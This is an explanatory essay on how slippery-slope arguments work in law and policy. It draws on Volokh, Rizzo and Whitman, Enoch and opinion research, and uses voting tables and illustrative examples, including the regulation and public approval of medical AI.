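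Volokh suggests the US income tax as a case for future study. Its top rate was 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s. The early tax may have made the later one possible by creating the means to collect it, but two world wars also gave governments an urgent need for money. A historian would have to separate the effect of the first tax from the effect of the wars, but can't observe what the United States would have done during the wars if it had never had the first tax.

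*Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, 2005) examines a better-documented sequence. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives, relying heavily on the rights of married couples. Three justices wrote that the decision "in no way interferes" with a state's regulation of sexual misconduct, and quoted a passage that counted homosexuality among the things a state may forbid. The Court later used the decision to support a right to contraception for unmarried people in 1972, a right to abortion in 1973 and an end to laws against homosexual conduct in 2003.

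The later opinions cited the earlier one, which is better evidence of its influence than the order of events alone. But judges who already favour a result will cite whatever precedent helps them, so the citations don't settle the matter. Volokh concedes that changing attitudes to sex may have caused all of these decisions. He also recalls that the Tennessee Supreme Court once refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that the same principle would force Tennessee to accept incest and harems. American law later accepted interracial marriage, but the slide the court predicted did not happen.

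Volokh suggests studying more cases of this second kind, in which slippage seemed plausible but did not occur. He expects different mechanisms to need different research. The voting model may be the easiest to test in advance, because researchers can ask people to rank 0, A and B before anyone votes, and ask the same people again after A passes. If few people put A last, the model predicts little slippage. To test political momentum, researchers would have to find out how strong legislators thought a movement was before and after its victory, and whether that belief changed their votes.

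## Rizzo and Whitman: how one accepted argument leads to another

Judges and legislators usually have to give reasons for moving from A to B, unlike the voters in Volokh's camera example, and Rizzo and Whitman build their theory on this. They argue that when people accept a justification for A, they become more likely to accept a related justification for B. They therefore describe slippery slopes in law, ethics and public policy as "slopes of arguments". A may also have practical effects, such as higher costs, but in their theory these matter only if they change which arguments people find persuasive.

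Anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument is predicting which arguments other people will later find convincing, including some that nobody has made yet. Doing this well requires knowing how those people reason.

### Four levels of argument

Rizzo and Whitman sort what people argue about into four levels. A decision settles a particular case. A rule links a type of situation to an action, such as "in a rear-end collision, the driver behind pays". A theory explains why the rule is a good one, perhaps because the driver behind can more easily prevent the accident. A research program, a term they borrow from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, is the set of basic assumptions and methods that a community shares, which limits the theories its members take seriously. People often settle an argument at one level by appealing to the next, more general level.

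Suppose a student misses an exam and asks to take it later. The professor refuses because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student replies that a great-aunt has died, and that the rule should make an exception for deaths in the family because its purpose is to excuse people with good reasons. The professor may answer that a great-aunt is too distant a relative, which accepts the student's theory of what the rule is for, or may offer a different theory, that the rule also exists to limit professors' discretion. But a professor who said that exam rules existed to maximise the professor's own satisfaction would have left the research program that teachers and students share.

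If the professor gives in, it may be unclear whether the rule has changed or the professor has just chosen not to apply it this time. The next student will naturally say that it has changed.

The levels matter because precedents extend to similar cases, and what counts as similar depends on a theory. An orange resembles a banana because both are fruit, and a banana resembles a cigar because both are long and thin, but it doesn't follow that an orange resembles a cigar. To predict how far a precedent will extend, we need to know which similarities later decision-makers will care about. A slippery slope that is stopped at one level can also start again at another. For example, a court may refuse every exception to a fixed age limit and then face the argument that the limit itself should be a year lower.

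### Four ways an argument can spread

In the simplest process, courts follow precedent when a new case is similar to an earlier one. Suppose cases fall on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against, and judges treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court takes the action at 0.95, then at 0.90 because that case is similar, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.10, where the action is plainly wrong. If the early cases had come from the other end, the court would have ended up refusing the action where it was plainly right. The slide happens because the court compares each new case with the latest one. A court that always compared new cases with the original would stop just above 0.85.

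In the altered-incentives process, A changes the facts to which people apply their arguments. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a government that starts paying for everyone's healthcare. People no longer bear the full medical cost of overeating, so they may take more risks with their health, an effect economists call moral hazard. This raises taxpayers' bills and gives them a reason to support limits on fatty or sugary food, even though they may value personal freedom as much as before. The process makes it more expensive to reject B, unlike Volokh's cost-lowering slope, in which A reduces the cost of adopting it.

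The slope can work without moral hazard, because taxpayers now pay for other people's risky habits even if those habits stay the same. Illness is unpleasant, so people may not become much more reckless just because the state will pay for their treatment. But the slope does require voters to think that saving money is a good enough reason to restrict how others live. As evidence, Rizzo and Whitman cite California's motorcycle helmet law, which took effect in 1992. Legislators supported it partly to save public money, because fewer than half of the people hospitalised after motorcycle accidents had private insurance. This shows that legislators can find the cost argument persuasive, but they also wanted to prevent deaths and injuries, so they might have passed the law without that argument.

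Rizzo and Whitman also describe "separately validated propositions", in which majorities approve two policies one at a time, although hardly anyone wants both together. For example, 0 could be the present welfare system, A a more generous one, and B the more generous system with tighter limits on immigration.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
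| 49% | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| 49% | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| 2% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Vote in favour** | | **51%** | **51%** | **2%** |

The generous system passes with 51% of the vote. The 49% who voted against it now have to help pay for it, so they want fewer newcomers to claim it. They join the 2% who wanted both changes and pass the immigration limits, also with 51%. Yet 98% of voters like the result less than the system they started with.

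These voters belong to three of the six groups in Volokh's table, in more extreme proportions. The figures are invented, and the result is fragile. If bills needed 55% to pass, neither one would. If someone proposed going back to 0, 98% of voters would have reason to agree. Rizzo and Whitman answer that reversing a policy is often costly, but the cost would have to be enormous to deter almost the entire electorate. The example proves such an outcome is possible, but a milder version would be easier to believe.

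Courts can combine propositions in this way without a vote. When Rizzo and Whitman were writing, *Roe v. Wade* held that a fetus was not a legal person for the purposes of abortion, but American courts often treated it as one when an attacker or a drunk driver killed it. Supporters of abortion rights could fear that the criminal cases would undermine *Roe*, while opponents could fear that *Roe* would stop prosecutors from charging such an attacker with murder. Both fears assume that judges care strongly about consistency. In 2002 a Michigan appeals court held that a pregnant woman may use deadly force to protect a fetus, but called the question of whether it was a person "not pertinent". Rizzo and Whitman find this ruling hard to reconcile with *Roe*, but it also suggests that courts can tolerate the contradiction. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 without declaring that a fetus is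 a person.

The last process, Humean beneficence, is named after the philosopher David Hume, who observed that helping a particular person is immediately rewarding, whereas the benefit of general rules comes from following the whole system. A judge may find it cruel to enforce a contract against a well-meaning person who signed it without thinking. Rizzo and Whitman assume that judges weigh such sympathy against the harm to their reputations from departing from precedent. At first, only the most compassionate judges make exceptions. Later judges can cite those exceptions, so making another looks less rebellious.

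As an invented example, suppose judges' sympathy runs from 1 to 10 and making an exception does 9 points of damage to a judge's reputation. Only a judge with a sympathy of 10 will make one. If that exception lowers the damage to 8, a judge at 9 will make one too, which lowers it to 7, and so on. Eventually judges enforce contracts less strictly than any of them would have dared to at the start. Most may think the law has become too lenient, but the judge who makes an exception enjoys being kind, while everyone shares the harm of less reliable contracts. Appeals courts could stop this by reversing the early exceptions, so that later judges couldn't cite them.

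### When slippage is more likely

Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage, other things being equal, when decision-makers hold different theories, when they share a theory that is either vague or clear but hard to apply to the facts, or when the research program is loose.

Disagreement between judges can move the law from A to B even when neither judge would have gone that far alone. Rizzo and Whitman quote an example from the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg. Judge Y would accept an intermediate case but not B. Judge X sees no difference between the two and would reject both. Once Y accepts the intermediate case, X has to respect that precedent and, still seeing no difference, accepts B.

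Vague terms give judges more room to extend a rule by analogy. In the eighteenth century, courts released people from contracts made under duress only if they had suffered imprisonment or feared for life or limb. The modern American rule covers any wrongful threat that overcomes a person's free will, so judges have to decide which threats are wrongful and when a person's will is free.

Even a precise standard can be vague in practice. An economist can define the efficient level of care for drivers exactly, but courts see only an unrepresentative sample of accidents, so they may not know what level is efficient and fall back on earlier rulings. A loose research program makes all these problems worse, because people can more easily introduce theories that conflict with existing ones. Rizzo and Whitman don't measure any of the four factors, so their list is better for comparing two areas of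 law than for estimating how likely B is.

### Three objections and their replies

Rizzo and Whitman give another reply to the automaton objection, which holds that people can refuse B later. They argue that A can make refusal harder without taking away anyone's free will. Taxpayers could refuse to regulate diets after the state takes over healthcare, but refusing would cost them more than before. Similarly, a judge can reject an argument that follows from an earlier ruling, but has to explain why.

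Economists might raise what Rizzo and Whitman call the imputation objection: if A leads to something terrible, A should already look like a bad idea, so it is puzzling that anyone needs a warning. Rizzo and Whitman answer that people who raise this objection already accept that A's consequences count against it. The warning is useful because people often overlook distant harms. Some decision-makers also have little reason to consider those harms even when they see them. A judge, for example, may enjoy making an exception while others bear most of the harm.

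According to the presentism objection, the people who adopt B will presumably think it is good, so there's no reason to prefer today's values to theirs. Rizzo and Whitman reply that A may change people's circumstances rather than their values. If values do change, people can still have views now about which values they want to hold later. Rizzo and Whitman admit they are presentist in one sense, since anyone deciding now has to use their current values.

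The reply about changed circumstances is stronger than the one about changed values. A taxpayer who comes to support diet rules may dislike them as much as ever and wish the state had never taken over medical bills. Almost anyone can make the reply about changed values, even the preacher who warned in 1846 that freed black men might become judges, since he was also defending the values of his time.

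### An illustration with a medical AI

Two AI policies that are each popular on their own could combine into one that few people wanted. Suppose that only doctors and pharmacists may use a powerful medical AI system (0). One proposal opens it to the public (A). A later proposal keeps public access but requires users to register under their real names and the company to store their conversations for investigators (B).

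Suppose 40% of voters want public access without registration, but would rather do without the system than have someone keep a record of their medical questions. Another 45% would prefer to keep the system restricted to professionals, but if the public can use it, they want investigators to be able to trace anyone who asks how to make a poison. The other 15% want public access with registration, and like the present restrictions least. Public access passes with 55%, and registration then passes with 60%, even though the first two groups, 85% of voters, would rather have kept the old restrictions than have public access with registration.

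Two separate polls, one finding 55% support for public access and the other 60% support for registering public users, could not establish that this would happen. The share who want both could be anywhere from 15%, as here, to 55%, in which case most people would want the combined policy. Pollsters would have to ask the same people to rank all three outcomes. The rankings of the 40% who want access without registration matter most. If they would accept registration rather than lose access, 55% prefer B to the old restrictions and there is much less to regret.

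One would also need to know why the 45% want registration. If they already wanted records of what doctors asked the system, A did not create that demand. The sequence also would not start if enough of the 40% foresaw registration and voted against public access.

### From nudges to bans

In their 2009 paper *Little Brother Is Watching You*, Rizzo and Whitman applied the theory to what they call the new paternalism. Its best-known supporters, the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein, want policies that help people choose better by their own standards while leaving them free to choose otherwise. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit before cake, or an employer might enrol workers in a pension plan they can leave.

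Rizzo and Whitman object that Sunstein and Thaler measure freedom of choice by how burdensome it is to opt out. On that measure, moving the cake and requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets differ only in degree, because a motorcyclist can still choose to risk the fine. Without a sharp line between a nudge and a ban, each small increase in the burden of opting out is easier to defend.

Justifications can also broaden. Campaigners first defended smoking bans in public buildings mainly as protection for bystanders. Studies then showed that the bans also led smokers to smoke less, and campaigners increasingly cited this benefit. This made it easier to justify bans on beaches, where smoke does little harm to other people. The restrictions on aircraft fit the theory less well. US regulators required separate smoking sections in 1973, banned smoking on domestic flights under two hours in 1988 and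 on all scheduled domestic flights in 1990, and extended the ban to international flights in 2000. The need to protect people who can't leave the cabin justifies every step, so no new argument was necessary.

Rizzo and Whitman add that officials may share the biases that nudges are supposed to correct. In one experiment, people became more likely to choose a medium-quality camera when the experimenters also offered an expensive one. If officials are similarly drawn to the middle option, each new restriction may shift what they regard as the middle. They call this part of their argument tentative because nobody had tested how these biases affect slippery slopes.

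Sunstein and Thaler reply that an easy way to opt out limits how far their policies can slide. Rizzo and Whitman doubt that later officials will care as much about preserving it. In Cato Unbound (2010), an online debate journal, Thaler mocked their worry as "nudgephobia", a fear of being nudged down a slope while standing on flat ground, though Rizzo and Whitman dispute that the ground is flat.

### Where slippage should stop

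Volokh starts from votes and costs, and his cost-lowering slope requires neither precedent nor a change in anyone's moral views. His account overlaps with Rizzo and Whitman's, since he also discusses precedent and attitudes, and their welfare example is a voting model. But the two accounts can lead to different predictions about where a slide will end.

Suppose a city installs street cameras on the grounds that people have little privacy in a public street. The system could also receive pictures from cameras inside people's homes at almost no extra cost. On Volokh's cost-lowering account, the city might well connect them if enough voters want full use of equipment they have already paid for. On Rizzo and Whitman's account, the original justification should help to prevent this, because it does not apply indoors. If the city had instead argued that the police may record anything that helps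 them solve crimes, that argument would already justify recording in homes, even if connecting the cameras were expensive. Volokh would then expect the cost to discourage the city from connecting them, whereas Rizzo and Whitman would expect the accepted argument to keep pushing the city to do so.

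## The sceptics: why a first step may reduce the pressure for a second

Schauer, Volokh, and Rizzo and Whitman all concede that many slippery-slope arguments are bad. David Enoch goes further and thinks people should give them up altogether. Other critics reply that law has plenty of good places to stop, or that whatever caused the first step would have caused the second anyway. Sometimes the first step makes the second less likely, because it gives people what they wanted or turns them against the whole idea.

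### Enoch's argument against all such arguments

Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, makes a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. Such arguments depend on people being imperfect at drawing distinctions and acting on them, since otherwise they could take the first step and stop. But the people who judge these arguments have the same weakness, so they will sometimes misjudge which distinctions people will stick to. Using good slippery-slope arguments will therefore lead people to use bad ones, and Enoch concludes that people ought not to use slippery-slope arguments at all.

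Enoch's argument against using slippery-slope arguments is itself a slippery-slope argument, but that does not refute it. If all such arguments are worthless, people should stop using them anyway, and if some are good, Enoch's may be one of them.

But then Enoch's argument needs the same support as any other, because it depends on how many bad arguments people would accept and what they would lose by ignoring the good ones. Suppose a legislature considers 100 first steps, each worth one unit of benefit, and ten of them will lead to a harmful B. Legislators who ignore slippery-slope arguments adopt all 100. Those who listen but judge the arguments badly reject seven of the ten dangerous steps and 30 of the 90 harmless ones, so they give up 37 units of benefit and avoid seven Bs. On these invented figures, ignoring the arguments is better only if each B does less than about five units of harm,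 so poor judgment is a good reason to ignore warnings about minor harms but not about disasters.

Nobody can fill in such figures for most real proposals. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends a precautionary kind of slippery-slope argument for these cases. But precaution alone can't settle whether to accept A, because refusing it may also be dangerous.

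Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014) describes experiments by the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who concluded that people can tell likely developments from unlikely ones. In one experiment, participants found arguments about how to punish various crimes more convincing when the starting point and endpoint were more alike. But this doesn't show whether people's predictions come true. Jefferson points out that people disagree about which cases are alike. Campaigners who warned that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage between species may have been sincere, because they thought both unnatural, but they failed to see how obvious the difference was to everyone else. Enoch's worry seems most justified when people have to predict the behaviour of others whose values they don't share.

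### Places to stop

The law professor Rick Hills raised a different objection after California's Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. Opponents of the ruling warned that courts would have to strike down one law on sexual conduct after another. Hills answered that the remedy for a slippery slope is a "conceptual ledge". In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, he argues that anyone who bothers to look will find many natural stopping points.

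A stopping point can be sensible even if its exact position is arbitrary. Jefferson notes that a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that is no reason to have no limit. Some legal lines have also survived strong pressure to extend them. American courts let governments ban obscenity. People have argued that it is inconsistent to ban material that appeals to a depraved interest in sex but not Nazi propaganda that appeals to an interest in violence. The courts had resisted such arguments when Volokh was writing.

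The Volokh Conspiracy answers Hills much as Volokh answers the automaton objection, by arguing that later judges and voters may ignore a distinction they could draw. Dutch courts, for example, began by declining to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended this to patients who were suffering unbearably but not dying, and later to patients whose suffering was mental, including a 50-year-old woman who had lost both her sons. The difference between physical and mental suffering was easy to state, but the court decided that it was irrelevant.

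Rizzo and Whitman expect a line to hold better if people can see a reason for it. Someone who wants to allow early abortions but not infanticide might draw the line where the fetus develops a functioning cerebral cortex, because many of the capacities people associate with being a person depend on it. Volokh used the same kind of reasoning to reject a popular slippery-slope argument. He thought same-sex marriage was unlikely to do much to advance polygamy, although he warned that some slogans for same-sex marriage, such as "love should prevail over arbitrary legal restrictions", could also help polygamy.

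### When something else causes both steps

The Incidental Economist makes the common-cause objection with an example from the American debate over compulsory health insurance. Opponents said that if Congress could make people buy insurance, it could make them buy broccoli. The blog replies that Congress has no reason to require broccoli purchases. If Congress did require both, the cause would be a shared agenda, and one could just as well say that the broccoli law had led to the insurance law.

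A common cause can look like a slippery slope. Suppose half of all legislatures are keen on regulation and half are reluctant. The keen ones adopt A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, while the reluctant ones adopt A 20% of the time and B 10%. Within each group, adopting A doesn't change the chance of adopting B. Even so, B passes in 42% of the legislatures that adopt A and in only 18% of those that don't.

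Real cases seldom fall into such clear categories. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and said the commission was concerned only about children buying cigarettes from machines. In 2000, as Volokh recounts, the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The earlier measure may have made the later one easier, or the commission may have disliked smoking throughout and become bolder as the public came to dislike it too.

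But people with a shared agenda may need A to get B. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured disarming the public, defended a ban on assault weapons as a purely symbolic step that would prepare people for confiscation. He thought a handgun ban would never come without it. If he was right, A was necessary for B even though the same agenda lay behind both.

The broccoli example also assumes that A doesn't change people's reasons for supporting or opposing B. In Rizzo and Whitman's healthcare example, A gives taxpayers a new motive to regulate diets. To distinguish this effect from a common cause of both A and B, researchers could compare legislatures where A narrowly passed with similar ones where it narrowly failed. If B became equally common in both groups, A probably had little effect on B.

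### How A can reduce support for B

Volokh mentions in a footnote that refusing A may itself lead to B. The simplest reason is that A satisfies some voters who would otherwise support B. Suppose 25% of voters want B, 35% want A but would accept B over no change, and 40% want no change. B gets 60% if the only alternative is no change, but 25% once A is in place. People who fear B may therefore have good reason to support A, and campaigners who want B may have good reason to oppose it.

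A can also break up the coalition that won it. Many members may still like B but stop giving time and money once the most urgent problem seems solved. Volokh notes that activists and donors prefer contested issues to lost causes and certain victories. The people who remain are more likely to want B, and may seem extreme without the moderates beside them. But successful movements rarely disband. Their paid staff want to keep their jobs and know how to run a campaign, so they will probably find something new to propose. Losing the moderates therefore does more to prevent B if it needs broad public support than if a few experienced lobbyists can obtain it.

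If A fails visibly, people may turn against B as well. California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But failure can also lead to B, as when people evade the mild marijuana ban in Volokh's example. The outcome depends on whether people blame the policy itself or think the government applied it too weakly.

Prohibition's own failure and its opponents' momentum both worked against the American ban on alcohol. Its supporters looked unbeatable in 1919, but they suffered their first political defeat in 1923, when New York repealed its own prohibition law. A history that Volokh cites describes the "tremendous psychological lift" this gave their opponents. National Prohibition ended in 1933.

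Unlike failure, backlash can happen even when A works as intended. A gives opponents something to organise against, as when US voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026. No one has to change their mind for this to happen, since people who always disliked A may only now bother to vote. Evidence that people turn against A is harder to find. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin et al., 2016) used online and natural experiments to look for such a reaction to gains in gay rights in the United States, and found none.

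### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that voters treat government policy in a similar way. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P is the current level of a policy, P* is the level the public would like, and R is its demand for more. If P rises and P* stays the same, R falls. Voters may be perfectly happy with the increase and still want no more.

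Wlezien tested this with repeated surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and several social programmes. He compared the answers with the money Congress had approved. Support for more spending dropped when spending rose and grew when it fell. The level of spending people wanted also changed over time because of other influences.

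This is serious evidence against the idea that governments usually create an appetite for more of whatever they do. But falling demand does not rule out slippage, because A may also raise P*. Suppose the public would like 40 units of a policy when it has none, and each unit it gets raises its preferred level by half a unit. At 0 it wants 40 more. At 40 it prefers 60, so it wants 20 more. At 80 it is satisfied. Demand for more has fallen at every step, as Wlezien would predict, yet the policy has gone twice as far as the public originally wanted. Pollsters who measured only R would miss this unless they also asked people, before and after each change, what level they thought right.

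*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson et al., 2021) found this pattern mainly on issues that divide the American parties, such as the size of government. On equality for women, black Americans and gay people, opinion moved in a liberal direction for decades, and the law often moved the same way. This could be because new laws changed attitudes or because changing attitudes produced the laws.

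If the public treats AI like defence spending, support for limits should rise as AI spreads. The best-known series of surveys, by the Pew Research Center, only partly supports this. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, but was about the same in 2025, at 50%, although more people were using AI by then. The early rise fits the thermostat model, but frightening news stories could also explain it. Concern is also not quite the same as wanting limits. A better test would ask people every year whether they want more limits, fewer or about the same, and compare places where AI spread quickly with places where it spread slowly.

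Voters' growing reluctance will also do little to stop B if the decision belongs to an agency or a company that doesn't have to respond to them.

### Stops that people can build in

Supporters of A who fear B can try to make B harder to adopt. If they succeed, they also reduce the slippery slope inefficiency. Each way of making B harder to adopt works against some slippery slope mechanisms but does little about others.

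A constitutional right can rule out B directly. If the courts will strike down a total gun ban, a gun owner has less reason to fear that registration will make confiscation cheaper or give gun-control campaigners momentum. This protection depends on judges' willingness to enforce the right, and courts are subject to slippery slopes too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* adds that such a right may change attitudes and eventually undo A. Something like this may have happened after the US Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own a gun in 2008. In 2022 it struck down New York's century-old rule that people needed a special reason to carry a gun in public, though new justices had joined the Court in between, so the earlier ruling was not the only possible cause.

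Equality rights can have the opposite effect, because a court may order a government that has adopted A to adopt B as well. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Maine, which paid for some children to attend private schools, could not exclude religious ones. Courts avoid this result when they review laws deferentially, accepting any distinction for which the government has a plausible reason. The Court took this approach to assisted suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Equality Slippery Slopes* recounts how the Court refused to hold that a state which lets dying patients have life support removed must also let others take lethal drugs. Such a ruling stops judges from imposing B, but legislators may still find the unequal treatment unfair and choose B themselves.

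Political deals can keep a first step from creating momentum for the next. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests combining a new gun control with the relaxation of an old one, so that neither side looks like the winner. An ordinary compromise on a smaller gun control would still be a victory for one side. But if the new control is a register, it would make confiscation cheaper even with such a deal. A deal can also include a promise about B, the later step. Volokh imagines a law that allows cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, but says that only the driver, and not the car's owner, may be punished. A later legislature could repeal that clause, though it might be embarrassed to do so. Lobby groups that must keep working together have more reason to honour such deals than voters who never made them.

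Bright lines work against small steps from one case to the next. Rizzo and Whitman consider a rule that allows the execution of murderers only if their IQ is above 70. A judge who applies it need not ask whether this defendant resembles the last one. But the line can move step by step. Someone will ask why a person with an IQ of 70 should live when a person with 71 may die, and if the line moves to 69, the same question arises. An experiment by Corner and colleagues, which Jefferson also describes, suggests how this could happen. Participants decided whether an area had enough animal species to count as one of outstanding natural beauty. Many who had said no changed their minds when they learned that a similar area had received the status. Moral lines may be firmer, since few participants can have felt strongly about this one.

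Rizzo and Whitman suggest that a legal line may last longer if it is only a presumption. Most people under eighteen are legally children, but a court can declare an unusually independent teenager an adult without lowering the age for everyone. This gives people with a strong case less reason to challenge the rule, though later courts may treat the exceptions as precedents. Rigid lines also carry risks. Florida used a strict IQ cutoff of 70 to decide who was too intellectually disabled to execute, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 2014 because it ignored the tests' margin of error.

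A supermajority requirement makes B harder to pass. In the street-camera example, neither step wins two-thirds of the vote, so requiring two-thirds for every change would also block the useful cameras. If only archives and face recognition needed two-thirds, the city could have the cameras without the second step.

Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, argues that supermajority rules also make the changes that do pass incremental. Suppose voters' favourite policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the present policy is 20, and everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their favourite. Under majority rule, a proposal of 79 can pass. If change needs 75% of the vote, nothing above 30 can. Once the policy is at 30, no further increase can get 75%, so small steps do not add up as long as voters keep their views and pay attention. But if the first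 step changes voters' views, or if voters ignore minor changes, the rule still allows the small steps they are least likely to resist.

People can also remove the supermajority requirement itself in stages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* lists changes to supermajority rules among the first steps that may lead to others. In 2013, Democrats in the US Senate ended the 60-vote requirement for advancing most nominations but kept it for Supreme Court nominations. In 2017, Republicans ended it for those too.

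An expiry date forces legislators to vote for A again if they want to keep it. This counters inertia and the tendency to leave a small measure alone because nobody has time to fight it. Congress let the assault weapons ban, which Krauthammer had hoped would lead to confiscation, expire in 2004. But an expiry date does not recover money already spent, and officials who have built a system or learned to rely on it will argue for keeping it. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

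## Does official approval make people accept the next step?

Few people have time to work out whether an AI system can safely prescribe medicine, but almost anyone can find out whether the state allows it. If people take that permission (A) as a sign that such systems are safe, they may be more willing to accept a bolder step (B). Volokh lists this mechanism as the attitude-altering slope.

### Legality as evidence

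Volokh thinks it is often sensible to use the is-ought heuristic, which treats the law as evidence of what is right, although it is a fallacy to conclude that something must be right because the law allows it. In his example, a non-expert who trusts Congress to be right about 70% of the time takes its ban on peyote as a sign that the drug is dangerous.

How much the ban should influence someone depends on what they believed before. Suppose "right 70% of the time" means that Congress bans 70% of dangerous drugs and leaves 70% of harmless ones alone. Then

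odds of danger after the ban = odds before the ban × 70/30

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that peyote was dangerous should raise that estimate to 70% after the ban, while someone who started at 10% should raise it only to about 21%. Anyone who thinks Congress does no better than a coin toss should not change their estimate.

The same reasoning applies to permissions. A person who is unsure whether AI can safely prescribe has good reason to feel more confident once a regulator has investigated and concluded that it can. But this person may then place the same confidence in a different system that the regulator never examined.

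### Permissions outlast their limits

Whether A helps B also depends on why people think the government adopted A. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that it is acceptable for the government to photograph lawbreakers, and others that it is acceptable for it to record anything people do in public. Only the broader conclusion helps a campaign for cameras on every street.

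In 1979, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for not requiring a warrant for telephone records: the numbers dialed revealed little about the conversation, callers had voluntarily given them to the phone company, and callers knew the company kept such records because their monthly bills listed long-distance calls. The ruling framed the 2001 debate in Congress over tracking the email addresses people wrote to and the web pages they visited, but by then both sides had largely forgotten the point about bills. It would have helped opponents of tracking, since internet providers didn't send customers a list of the pages they had visited. Few people asked whether the 1979 ruling was right, or pointed out that a constitutional practice can still be bad policy.

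People also often drop the word "falsely" from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that free speech does not protect someone "falsely shouting fire in a theatre". Volokh searched a database of US news published before 2002 and found 333 uses of the phrase about shouting fire, but only 72 with "falsely" in front. The word matters because a true warning of fire may save lives. People have used the shortened phrase against many other things, including a student's proposal for a school anarchy club.

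Volokh suggests that people forget the limits on legal rights because each new right reminds them of what the rights have in common, whereas each exception comes up only once. For example, copyright, trademark and publicity rights all let someone control how others use certain words or images, but each has its own exceptions. Similarly, Utah's refill and acne pilots both let an AI prescribe but have different rules for medical review. Someone who remembers only that an AI may prescribe may see nothing remarkable in a third pilot. But Volokh chose his cases to show people forgetting limits, and he doesn't count the cases in which they remembered them.

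### How well AI fits Volokh's conditions

Volokh expects approval to change more minds when many people have no strong views on the subject, when they weigh practical considerations rather than follow an ideology, when they trust the institution that decided, and when the question seems to need an expert. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven.

Of these conditions, AI best fits the one about expertise. Patients interviewed for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* wanted outside assurances about medical AI, including about its accuracy and the size of the studies behind it. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that people who were comfortable with an AI tool for supporting medical decisions were more likely to want the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it. They may have been treating approval as a sign of safety, much as Volokh's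 non-expert relies on the ban on peyote to judge whether the drug is dangerous.

Patients also seem fairly pragmatic. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults. Respondents were more likely to trust and choose a medical AI if it performed better, if a clinician was present and if the FDA had approved it. Certification by a national or local body helped too. The same people may be much less pragmatic about AI in policing or war.

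It is harder to say whether people already have strong views. Half of Americans expressed concern in Pew's 2025 survey, but that was a general worry, not a firm opinion about acne prescriptions. If the people in Bracic's survey had already made up their minds, such details would not have affected their answers. Approval is therefore more likely to change opinions on narrow technical questions than on issues people already fight about, such as data centers.

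How much people trust an approval depends on who gives it. Patients apparently trust the FDA enough for its approval to affect their choices. A company that widens access to its own model can expect less deference, especially since 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of big technology companies in 2024. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people in Taiwan with more confidence in government and corporations were also more willing to accept AI.

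Research on certification labels gives less support to Volokh's theory. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes mixed results, including a 2024 study in which labels for AI had no effect. Seals on shopping websites have increased trust, but a label may add little when people already find a system trustworthy. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports an experiment in which learning that a regulator had approved an AI device raised the odds that people intended to use it by 73%. If half would have intended to use it anyway, the share would rise to about 63%. Learning of the approval also reduced their doubts, but it did not make them more likely to say they would trust the device's results. Perhaps they were willing to try the device but not ready to rely on it.

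### What changed after the marriage rulings

The best-known tests of how legal decisions affect opinion concern same-sex marriage. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) began with an experiment before the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2015. More than 1,600 people read either that the Court was likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage or that it was unlikely to (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

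The actual ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed another 1,063 people several times between March and late July. Immediately after the decision, they thought public support was much higher than they had before, but their own opinions did not reliably change. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the researchers wrote that the jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly.

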